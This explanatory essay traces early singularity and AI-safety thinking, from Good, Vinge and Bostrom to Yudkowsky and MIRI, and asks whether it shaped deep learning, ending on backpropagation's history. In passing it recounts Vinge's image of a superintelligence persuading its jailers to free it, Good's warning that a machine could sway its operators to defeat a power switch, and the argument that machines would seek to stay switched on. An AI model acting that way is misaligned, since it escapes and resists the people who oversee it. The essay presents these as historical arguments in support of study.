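# Did early AI-safety and singularity thinking influence deep learning research?

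## What is being asked, and who were the early thinkers?

Deep learning is the method behind most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), including chat assistants and the programs that beat the best human players of Go. It trains a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes a number on. The strengths start out random. During training, the network produces a prediction about an example, such as which animal a photograph shows or which word comes next in a sentence. A training procedure then adjusts every strength slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

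Neural networks existed for decades before they became successful. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates their success to 2012, when better hardware let researchers make the networks large and deep. Image recognition improved sharply. Researchers then used neural networks to reach human-level play at most Atari games, beat a Go champion and make a breakthrough on protein folding.

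Over the same decades, a much smaller group of people, most of them outside neural network research, argued that machines would one day far surpass human intelligence. Some longed for this, and some thought it could kill everyone. They wrote about the singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make further change too fast to foresee, and later about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. "The early thinkers" here means everyone who wrote on these subjects up to 2014, hopeful or alarmed. Several leading AI companies now name AGI as their goal, which raises the question of whether the early thinkers influenced the technology those companies build.

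### The early thinkers, from Good to Bostrom

Before computers existed, people worried that machines could supplant humanity. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of this worry in *AI Risk & Opportunity* begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed a war to the death against machines to prevent it. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control.

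I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

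Although his proviso sounds worried, Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but said the value might be negative, since the human race could become redundant. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and spent much of the paper on a theory of the brain that he thought would partly explain the machine's behavior. Good was more worried in other writings that Muehlhauser collects. He wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination. In 1970 he called for an association to study the safeguards, and warned that a power switch would not be enough, because the machine could influence who its operators were.

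Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave this thinking the word "singularity". John von Neumann had spoken of a coming "singularity" in human affairs in the 1950s, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essential part. He first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, but the version that spread was a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In that talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

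Vinge was openly afraid. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and not as the scariest one. He thought nobody could stop the process, because if one country banned a step in automation, somebody else would take it first. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail. He asked his audience to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to their release. Yet he did not ask for less AI research. He wanted more attention to the third route, enhancing people with computers, which he thought was easier.

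The roboticist Hans Moravec started from similar premises but was more optimistic. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists two of his books. In *Mind Children* (1988), he said that human-level machines were feasible within fifty years. In *Robot* (1998), he expected them by 2040 and described them as the children of human minds. In a passage from *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec grants that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argues for rushing ahead, because sooner or later a virus or an asteroid will arrive that only a larger and more competent civilisation could survive.

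The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the hopeful version with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in the twenty-first century and a singularity in 2045. Burden et al. recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

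Much of the arguing took place outside books, on an email list launched in 1991 by the Extropians, a loose movement of people who wanted technology to remove the limits on human life and intelligence. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks on the list disputing Vinge's singularity. Vinge took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen. According to Muehlhauser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew on the list's discussions in their later public writing.

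Yudkowsky was at first the most impatient of the early thinkers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out to bring about the singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next. He thought that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that superintelligence had to come first. The plan called for a nonprofit institute funded by rich believers in Silicon Valley.

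Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Today MIRI describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders stated on its tax form that their purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two descriptions are compatible, because at that point Yudkowsky wanted both to speed up AI and to make it friendly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out what design would make a superhuman mind benevolent, and he still meant to build one.

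Yudkowsky (2008) later changed sides, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates the change to late 2002, when he concluded that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense, would have led to disaster. He writes that he had noticed the problem of friendliness by 2001 but had not felt that failure was a real possibility. Once he felt it was, he decided that nobody should go ahead before knowing it was safe. MIRI turned to the problem of friendliness in about 2003, and its leaders now want AI development to stop. It calls itself the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. AI safety is research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that concerns what those systems aim at.

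The group grew from the mid-2000s. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, and the Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012. Its speakers included established researchers such as the roboticists Sebastian Thrun and Rodney Brooks, so it was one of the places where they met the early AI-safety and singularity thinkers. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the Extropian debaters, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis of LessWrong, a community site devoted to clear thinking and, increasingly, to AI risk. The communities around the two sites became known as rationalists. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the main funders of these early organisations.

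The period ends with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought together most of what the circle had argued in the previous decade, including two claims that Burden et al. single out. The first is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second, which Steve Omohundro had argued in much the same form in 2008, is that machines with quite different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and ideas that had been discussed on mailing lists and blogs reached newspapers and boardrooms.

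The early thinkers' feelings about superhuman machines only loosely matched what they wanted done. Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky were enthusiastic, while Vinge, Bostrom and the older Yudkowsky were alarmed. But Good and Moravec saw the danger and still wanted to go faster, and Vinge was afraid but thought delay futile. A reader of any of these thinkers, including the frightened ones, could conclude that superhuman machines were coming soon and mattered more than anything else, and the writer could not control how the reader acted on that belief.

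### Kinds of influence, and the rival answers

"Influence" can mean at least three things here, and people who disagree about the early thinkers often mean different ones. Technical influence is influence on the methods themselves, such as network architectures, training procedures and benchmarks. Showing it requires tracing a specific method back to its source. Institutional influence concerns who does the research, with what money and in which organisations. A donor with no programming skills may have a lot of it. Influence on the field's aims is harder to identify. It concerns what researchers believe they are building, for instance whether they consider AGI a sensible career goal or an embarrassing one.

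Four answers to the overall question are in circulation.

The first view is that there was almost no influence. Neural networks grew out of attempts to model the brain, statistics and cheap computing power, none of which depended on a theory of the singularity. The structure of the chapter by Burden et al. fits this view. In their history of thought about catastrophic AI risk, they treat the rise of deep learning as an "interlude", an outside event that they explain by hardware. They describe influence only in the other direction, with the success of deep learning drawing people and money into safety research and making it more experimental. This is only suggestive, since a short history of safety thinking wouldn't necessarily cover the origins of training methods.

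Others accept that account of the methods but point out that some founders and funders of the leading laboratories had moved in singularity circles. On this view, they built unusually ambitious organisations around a technology that others had invented.

A third group looks at what happened after 2014. People who entered AI because they feared it went on to do ordinary machine learning research, and some of their work became standard practice. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. If this is right, early thinkers such as Good and Yudkowsky mattered because they motivated the people who developed these techniques, and searching their writings for technical ideas would miss that influence.

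The last and broadest answer is that belief in the singularity drives the whole enterprise. On this view, if nobody expected superhuman machines, neural networks would be a useful tool for translation and sorting photographs, and nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Hostile critics hold this view. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for example, argued in 2024 that a bundle of ideologies, including singularitarianism, lies behind the race to build AGI. Some people sympathetic to AI safety have a similar fear, that the early warnings excited the people who went on to build the laboratories.

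The first and third answers conflict over facts about technique, which published papers can partly settle. People who hold the second and fourth answers can agree on who founded what, who paid and what everyone believed, and still disagree about what would have happened if those people had not been involved.

### The counterfactual test

We therefore measure a cause's influence counterfactually, by how much later, or how differently, the result would have come without it. If a result arrived in year T but would have arrived in year T′ without the cause, the cause brought it forward by T′ − T years.

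Suppose that in 2061 Ada, who took up computing after reading an essay on the singularity, publishes a new training method. In 2062, a group of statisticians who have never heard of the essay publish the same method. Ada truthfully credits the essay in her memoirs, but it brought the method forward by at most a year. If the statisticians had published in 2075 instead, the essay could have brought it forward by up to fourteen years. Ada's memoirs and papers would be the same in both cases, so researchers testing for influence have to spend much of their effort studying people whom the supposed influence never reached.

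The example also shows what "differently" adds. If the statisticians worked for a company that kept the method secret, the essay changed who could use it, even with only a year between the two. If the statisticians had read the essay, their work no longer shows independently when the method would have appeared without it, and the true gap may be much longer than a year. This matters for the early thinkers because they influenced each other. In a thought experiment, removing one person from a circle of friends may change very little because another would have stepped in, but removing the whole circle may have a very different result.

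The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best general reason to expect small gaps. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. For example, Newton and Leibniz both found calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both found natural selection. He also claimed that many discoveries with a single author would have had several, but scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them to a result usually drop it and leave no record. On this view, discoveries come from the state of knowledge and the problems a field shares. Merton still recognized genius, and thought of the great scientist as someone whose work it would have taken many others to replace, each supplying a part.

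Historians who think that science could have gone differently have two replies. First, people often decide only afterwards that several scientists made "the same discovery". Thomas Kuhn found that the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy had said noticeably different things, which only later physics made into one idea. Second, a list of multiples includes only discoveries that somebody made, so it cannot show which ones everybody missed, or the order in which discoveries might have come. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), Peter Bowler imagined a world in which Darwin had died young. He concluded that biologists would still have accepted evolution but would have come to natural selection decades later, and that both biology and the public quarrels over it would have looked different.

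Merton's argument is strongest where many groups work on the same problem with the same tools and can tell when they have succeeded, as in much of machine learning since 2012. It is weaker for institutions, because few people are able and willing to put a fortune into an odd research laboratory, and if one of them had not done so, another might not have stepped in a year later. The default guess should therefore be that a technique would have arrived only slightly later without the early thinkers' influence, unless the evidence suggests otherwise. There is more reason to keep an open mind about organisations and aims.

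The same test applies to the early thinkers' own ideas. Butler, Turing, von Neumann and Good each arrived at some version of the idea that machines could surpass their makers. Good knew Turing, so they did not all reach it independently, and Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas developed gradually, from person to person, over many decades. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in 2004, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Films had portrayed dangerous machines decades earlier, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). A researcher who hopes for AGI or fears it may therefore not have been influenced by anyone in this chronology.

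### How the evidence misleads

Citations are the easiest evidence to count, but they miss informal influence almost completely. Scientists cite the papers whose results they use, but seldom the blog or conversation that made them change career. The Extropian list is an extreme case, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private and Muehlhauser judged it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to publish them. Citations can also overstate influence, as when an author adds a famous name to an introduction for decoration. Records of co-authorship and funding show that two people worked together or that money changed hands, but not whether another partner or donor would have turned up.

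Recollections fill some of these gaps, but they can be distorted. People who succeeded like to remember that they saw it coming, and an organisation that wants credit for founding a field will place itself near the centre of the field's history. Regret distorts recollections too. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky presents his younger self as a technophile who could not imagine that the future might go wrong. But in his 1999 plan he describes many things going wrong, chiefly nanotechnological war, and bases his case for haste on that danger. The later account is not false, since he says in it that he had feared nanotechnology and had exempted only the singularity itself from doubt. But someone who read only the essay would take his early haste for simple optimism, when much of it came from fear of nanotechnological war.

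## What did the early thinkers expect of neural networks?

The early thinkers disagreed about neural networks. Good expected the first superhuman machine to contain a very large neural network. Bostrom argued in the 1990s for networks that learn the way the brain does. Yudkowsky rejected networks as a route to a thinking machine, and later added that they would be too opaque to make safe. His institute, MIRI, worked on mathematical logic instead.

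### Good's large network, taught like a child

Good developed his idea of an intelligence explosion while researchers were working on early neural networks. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM about the perceptron, a simple learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had recently designed. Most of the printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about neurons and how far a machine should imitate them. Near the end, Good gives an early version of his argument for an "explosion", starting from a machine that might cost $100 million.

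Good was not much impressed by Rosenblatt's results. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first contribution Good credited him with was choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity. But Good supported the general approach, because it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about thirteen to thirty years to develop. It would combine an ordinary computer, for the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, with partly random networks for the rest.

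In the lecture, Good also gave an early safety argument for working on one kind of AI rather than another. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, people would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to try to simulate intelligence with ordinary computer programs, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

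By 1965 the network had become the centre of the design. Good reasoned that computer parts might soon switch a million times faster than neurons. But the brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, so he thought the machine would probably need millions of units working in parallel too. He suggested connecting them by tiny radio transmitters. He also thought the builders wouldn't have to solve every problem about meaning in language, because the network could learn meanings through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, if they chose its parameters correctly.

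Good based his account of what would happen inside the network on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for a fraction of a second. To this he added smaller groups called subassemblies. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active for several seconds and help determine which assembly comes next. This gives the network a short-term memory. Reciting the digits of pi requires such a memory, because 6 may be followed by 5 in one place and by a different digit in another.

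One neuron would take part in many assemblies. To estimate how many, Good used an analogy with punched cards. Suppose that a card has N places for holes, that each of m keywords has its own random set of v holes, and that a document's card carries the holes for all its keywords. The cards can record the greatest variety of documents when about half the places are punched, which requires

(1 − v/N)^m ≈ 1/2.

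Good took m = 20 because he thought twenty questions was a reasonably fair game. This gives v/N ≈ 0.034, so a single word would occupy about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex. He said the figure was not much better than a guess. The principle behind it, that a network should spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, also describes modern networks fairly well.

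His learning rule is further from modern practice. Each artificial connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. If a connection helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, its strength would have a small chance of moving up one step, and if it went unused for a while, its strength would have a small chance of moving down. The rule depends on activity and does not use error, which guides the training of modern networks with many layers.

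Good was therefore right that the network would be large and parallel and that it would learn language from experience, though he offered this as speculation and said he was providing no blueprint. But the parts of his theory that a network researcher might have used came mainly from Hebb, whom such researchers could read directly, and Rosenblatt's perceptron prompted his first remarks on the intelligence explosion. In Good's case, the influence the texts show is that of neural network research on thinking about superintelligence.

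### Bostrom's case for copying the brain

Three decades later, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Like Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, Bostrom relied partly on forecasts of computing power. He also had to argue that somebody would know what program to run on the fast computers, and he based that argument on the brain.

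Bostrom first dismissed the main alternative, which was to enter knowledge by hand. A team had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into CYC, a very large database of common knowledge, but he doubted that such a project would persuade anyone sceptical of AI. He preferred a machine that could learn for itself from cameras, microphones and conversation with adults. Besides hardware, it would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. Sensory input was easy to supply, so his argument depended on the learning rules and the initial structure.

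Bostrom worried that evolution might have built a hopelessly complicated design into the human brain, with separate inherited machinery for each ability, but he thought the evidence was against this. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. If the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, engineers need to copy only a small amount of inherited design.

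Bostrom was less successful on learning rules. Most practical networks in 1998 learned by backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how to adjust each connection. He said that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. It also required someone to supply the correct output, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks. He hoped for more from Hebb's idea that connections strengthen when neurons are active together, probably supplemented by learning from reward. He thought the brain might use only two or three rules in all, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about them by about 2012.

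Deep learning did take off in 2012, but the date is a coincidence. The networks that succeeded used backpropagation on much faster hardware, and building them did not require neuroscientists to discover the brain's learning rules first. Researchers also found a plentiful source of the feedback that Bostrom thought was missing. If a network is trained to predict the next word of a text, the correct answer is already in the text, so no human teacher is needed. Bostrom's broader claim, that a fairly uniform network can acquire many different abilities from data without a separate hand-built part for each, has held up better.

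Bostrom kept the general view but became more careful about dates. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* repeated that one way to get the software was to find out how the brain works and copy nature's solution. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had outlined a case for early superintelligence without meaning to deny that there was a case against it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. According to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s summary, his 2014 book recounts how neural networks and other learning methods had displaced hand-written symbolic programs by around the 1990s, partly because the learning methods were less brittle.

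### Yudkowsky's two objections

On 14 September 1998, a subscriber to a mailing list wrote that artificial networks, although very simple, were already so effective at some tasks that one could expect memory, imagination and intuition to emerge from better ones. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that connectionism and its usual alternative, classical AI, were both "flat wrong". By "connectionism" he meant the view that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that a neural network has to capture it. By "classical AI" he meant the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. He wrote in capitals that thought had to be programmed by hand with lots of hard work.

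Yudkowsky modeled this work on Copycat, a program by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that solves small analogy puzzles. Hofstadter had broken analogy down into simpler operations, such as noticing groups and bonds between items, and Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for the rest of thought. In the design he proposed, a conscious upper level would direct fast, stupid routines the way a person uses a pocket calculator.

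When he returned to the subject ten years later on *Overcoming Bias*, he was more respectful of the mathematics. He explained backpropagation clearly, said that it worked well on a wide range of real problems, and thought it a deeper idea than the logic in most symbolic programs. The marketing annoyed him. He thought enthusiasts had presented neural networks as a rebellion against cold logic, and had then treated every failure of logical AI as evidence for their own approach. He argued that the failure of a thousand logical programs to produce intelligence is very little evidence about what will succeed, and that neural networks had been failing for thirty years as well. He admired a walking robot whose network of about twenty neurons had learned to run in around a minute, and he stressed that its builders had given each neuron its own equation and knew how the network worked.

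From these writings and others of the same period, we can separate two claims.

The first is that resemblance to the brain gives no reason to expect intelligence. The brain is a large parallel network and is intelligent, but an earthworm also has a network of neurons. Human intelligence may depend far more on the particular design that evolution selected than on being made of neurons. Yudkowsky also thought the resemblance was superficial, because a network trained by backpropagation works quite differently from living tissue. He did not change his mind quickly. Commenting on a later essay, the philosopher Colin Allen noted that Yudkowsky, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, accused the early proponents of intelligent neural networks of "wishful thinking".

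This claim is a direct reply to the sort of argument that Good and Bostrom made, but it answers Good's version less well. Good had said only that copying the brain without understanding it might work. To rule this out, Yudkowsky would have needed a reason to think that a builder must understand intelligence before producing it, even though evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

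The second claim concerns safety. Yudkowsky (2008) made it in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A draft is dated August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), so he wrote most of the chapter well before deep learning's successes. He argued that neural networks are opaque, in that the user has no idea how the network reaches its decisions and nobody can easily make it transparent afterwards. He also argued that the people who had spent decades improving networks hadn't been thinking about the long-term problem of friendliness, and that nobody could add friendliness to a finished design at the last moment. He feared a world in which mature, powerful and public techniques together produced unfriendly AI, and nobody could use them to build a friendly one without redoing thirty years of work.

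Yudkowsky illustrated how training can go wrong unnoticed with a story about a network that army researchers had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed its tests, but the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. He warned in a note that the story might be apocryphal. He used it against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and take it as their goal. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might instead learn to recognise something that had accompanied happiness in its training examples, such as pictures of smiles. Hibbard answered that the tank analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

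The two claims are independent, since someone can accept that networks may become highly intelligent and still think them too opaque to trust. The second claim is urgent only if the first was a poor prediction of what networks would achieve.

### Was he wrong, and about what?

After deep learning succeeded, members of LessWrong debated these writings at length. Some thought Yudkowsky had misjudged what neural networks could do, some thought he had got only the timing wrong, and others thought his actual points had been sound.

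Yudkowsky's critics thought he had plainly been wrong about neural networks, since he had made fun of people who were excited about them and the networks had then done extremely well. One critic collected his remarks, including a comment that he was "no fan of neurons", and asked readers whether they sounded like a person who expected networks to work. Others also criticized members of the community for continuing to take their beliefs about AI from his old essays when they should have been reading the deep learning papers.

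Yudkowsky's defenders replied that this oversimplified what he had said. They argued that his main point in 2008 was that people should look at a proposal's technical properties instead of asking which camp it belonged to. They also said that the networks of 2007 were very different from the ones that eventually succeeded, so he could hardly be blamed for not endorsing a design that nobody had invented. One defender added that if Yudkowsky had foreseen the power of modern networks, he would probably have kept quiet about it for safety reasons, so his public statements are a poor record of his predictions.

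The suggestion that Yudkowsky was deliberately silent is weak. As the critic pointed out, someone trying not to draw attention to neural networks would have said nothing, but Yudkowsky had ridiculed them in public. He could also have published an encrypted prediction and revealed it later. The argument about old and new designs is better, but it doesn't fully defend him, because the interesting question in 2008 was which line of research was promising. The defender eventually conceded this. The record was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment about which research would work, though not necessarily about which could be made safe.

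Gwern Branwen, an essayist with an early interest in the idea that neural networks improve greatly just by being made larger, gave the most careful defence of Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks can work and had objected mainly that they were inscrutable. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky's mistake was the timing, which almost everyone else also got wrong. Branwen himself had been interested in networks in 2008, because humans think with neurons and so some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. But he found the networks of the day astonishingly unimpressive. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work tirelessly, had little better to show than a win in a handwritten-digit contest. Branwen made an exception for Legg, who he said had been right about the prospects of deep learning but had expected far too much help from neuroscience.

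Another reader answered that there had been signs. In 2007 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, gave a lecture at Google about a network that compressed an image of a handwritten character into a layer of a few dozen units and then reconstructed it. Hinton could train the network on many unlabelled images and then add a small ordinary network to name the characters. The work had felt to this reader like the first real leap in decades.

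Branwen's account fits Yudkowsky's views from 2006 to 2008 much better than his views in 1998. In the chapter, Yudkowsky counts neural networks among the techniques that had "grown in power", and his nightmare makes sense only if such techniques might one day together produce a dangerous AI. But in 1998 he had told the mailing list that thought does not materialise inside a neural network and has to be programmed by hand. He was making a claim about what neural networks could do, and did not mention safety or dates.

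Yudkowsky has since admitted an error, but a narrower one than his critics allege. In a 2023 podcast with Lex Fridman, he recalled saying that stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind today's chat assistants, would not go all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4, then OpenAI's new language model, had already gone past the point where he expected the method to stop. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. Branwen took this as an admission about deep learning in particular, not about every possible neural network. In an earlier discussion, a member of MIRI's staff had conceded more broadly that Yudkowsky did not predict, before deep learning's successes, that neural networks would be a big deal, and that he expected a third approach, neither symbolic nor connectionist, to reach milestones such as mastering Go.

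Yudkowsky was wrong about capability, in the sense that matters for choosing what to work on. His mistake was about more than timing, since he had a different method in mind and that method has not produced a comparable system. His narrower point about resemblance still holds, because the successful networks owe little to detailed imitation of the brain. His claim about opacity has proved the most accurate. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the insides of networks, said in 2023 that his field still did not know what they do. Whether opacity makes networks impossible to control is a separate question. One critic argued that a network's important properties come mostly from its training data and surroundings, which people can restrict. He also saw no use in saying that other methods would have been safer if none of them ever had a chance of working.

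### What MIRI studied instead

MIRI's research followed from Yudkowsky's second objection. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, focuses on the risk that an intelligence explosion would cause a catastrophe. A friendly machine would have to preserve its goals through every round of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that methods that give only approximate results were unsuited to this, because a small error in one round could carry over into the next. He wanted a design with provably stable goals.

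By 2013 the institute was working on three main subjects. The first was self-reference in proofs, or how a machine can reason about the reliability of its own reasoning. The second was decision theory, specifically how a program should choose when others can read its code and predict what it will do. The third was logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in a mathematical statement that one has not had time to prove, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi.

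A result about self-reference, which Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, gives an idea of the work. Imagine a machine that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same policy. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it looks for a general guarantee, provable in T, that holds for every action b:

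If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P itself. Here P is "b is safe". If the machine could prove the guarantee for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including starting a nuclear war. So the machine cannot prove even this seemingly minimal guarantee for every action, as long as T is consistent and can show that at least one action is unsafe.

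The machine can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because T may be able to prove that the weaker system is sound. That successor must then give its own successor an even weaker one, and so on. A machine meant to improve itself would therefore lose some of its power to reason at each step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only partial solutions.

The theorem is a real discovery for its intended purpose, because it shows that an apparently reasonable design for a self-improving machine does not work. But people building neural networks could not use it. A network produces its output by multiplying and adding numbers, without searching for a proof that the output is safe, and engineers decide whether to replace one network with another by testing both. The theorem does not help them choose how many layers a network should have, what data to train it on or how to adjust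 its connections. MIRI's other subjects were similarly remote, because its researchers usually described idealised reasoners with far more computing time than any real machine has.

MIRI did not regard this as a failure, since it had never aimed to help network builders. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be addressing the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI would therefore do the work itself, by bringing together and funding people who could map the theoretical problems that had to be solved to reach a friendly AI. The staff member who later discussed the institute's record described its choice as a bet. MIRI thought that deep learning could not be made safe and looked for methods that could be. It expected that it would probably fail but thought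 the attempt was worthwhile.

Yudkowsky also used the history of neural networks to argue for starting early on a theory of friendliness. By his count, seventeen years passed between Rosenblatt's perceptron and backpropagation, although in hindsight the step looked like an afternoon's work. If capable people could take that long over something so simple, he reasoned, nobody could safely put off the theory on the grounds that AI was thirty years away.

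Shane Legg disagreed about how much safety work could be done before AGI was built. He did not object to theory, having written his doctoral thesis on universal intelligence, a formal measure of how well an agent does across all computable environments. He also considered AI the greatest risk of the century. But when a 2011 interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it a "chicken and egg" problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he did not see how they could make one safe. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI.

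A reader of the interview objected that understanding a range of possible designs is different from building one, and that researchers could first find a safe region and then explore inside it. This is right in principle, but it works only if the range includes the design that people eventually build. MIRI's proof-seeking machine was one of many possible designs, and the laboratories built a different one.

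## Where did the main advances in deep learning come from?

Over about sixty years, psychologists, engineers and computer scientists developed the design that the laboratories built. Most were trying to solve narrow problems, such as reading postcodes or translating long sentences. Research councils, the US Navy, a telephone company and later Google and Microsoft paid for the work. Early AI-safety and singularity thinkers contributed almost nothing to the methods. The main exception is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who also wrote about a coming singularity.

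### Backpropagation and its several discoverers

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on the limits of such networks. The standard example of a task such a network cannot do is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output unit turns on when its total input exceeds a threshold θ, and the two connections have strengths a and b. Each input alone must turn the unit on, so a > θ and b > θ. With no input the unit must stay off, so θ cannot be negative. But then a + b > θ, and the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on.

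Adding a "hidden" unit between input and output solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example in which both inputs feed a hidden unit with a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. It then sends −2 to the output unit, which cancels the +1 arriving from each input. Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could do this, but the field lacked a good rule for learning the connections, because a training example shows what the output should be but not what the hidden units should do.

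Backpropagation fills the gap by working backwards from the error. Write t for the correct output of a unit, o for its actual output, and f′ for how steeply its output responds to its input. The error signal of an output unit j is

δ_j = (t_j − o_j) f′_j.

A hidden unit has no correct output to compare with. Its signal is a sum over the units k that it feeds, with each unit's signal multiplied by the strength w of the connection to it:

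δ_j = f′_j Σ_k δ_k w_kj.

The procedure then changes the connection from unit i to unit j in proportion to δ_j o_i. One sweep backwards gives the adjustment for every connection and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once. Nudging each connection in turn to see whether the error falls would take a million runs for a single round of adjustments in a network with a million connections.

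A procedure that always moves downhill can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes Minsky still making this objection years later. Rumelhart and colleagues considered their main empirical result to be that this problem didn't matter for a wide variety of tasks.

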